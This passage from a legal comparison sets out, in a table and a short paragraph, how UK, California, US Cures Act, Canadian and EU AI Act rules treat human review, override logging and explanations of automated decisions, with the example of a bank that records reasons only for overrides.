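| UK data-protection law | Needed for meaningful involvement | Needed for meaningful involvement | No specific log of overrides | Not required, but useful as evidence |
| California | Needed for human involvement | Needed for human involvement | Not among the conditions | Not among the conditions |
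| US Cures Act exemption | Basis of the recommendation | Assumed | Not required | Not required |
| Canada's directive | Depends on the system's level | A human decides at levels III and IV | Decisions documented | Explanation owed to the person affected |

Where the law does require reasons, it usually requires them for the person affected by the decision. Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, for example, people can ask for an explanation of certain decisions that rely on a high-risk system. This right applies both when the reviewer overrode the system and when the reviewer agreed with it, and people are most likely to use it after a refusal. If a bank's screen collects reasons only for overrides, the bank will have no reason from the reviewer on file when the system rejected an applicant and the reviewer accepted the rejection with a click.
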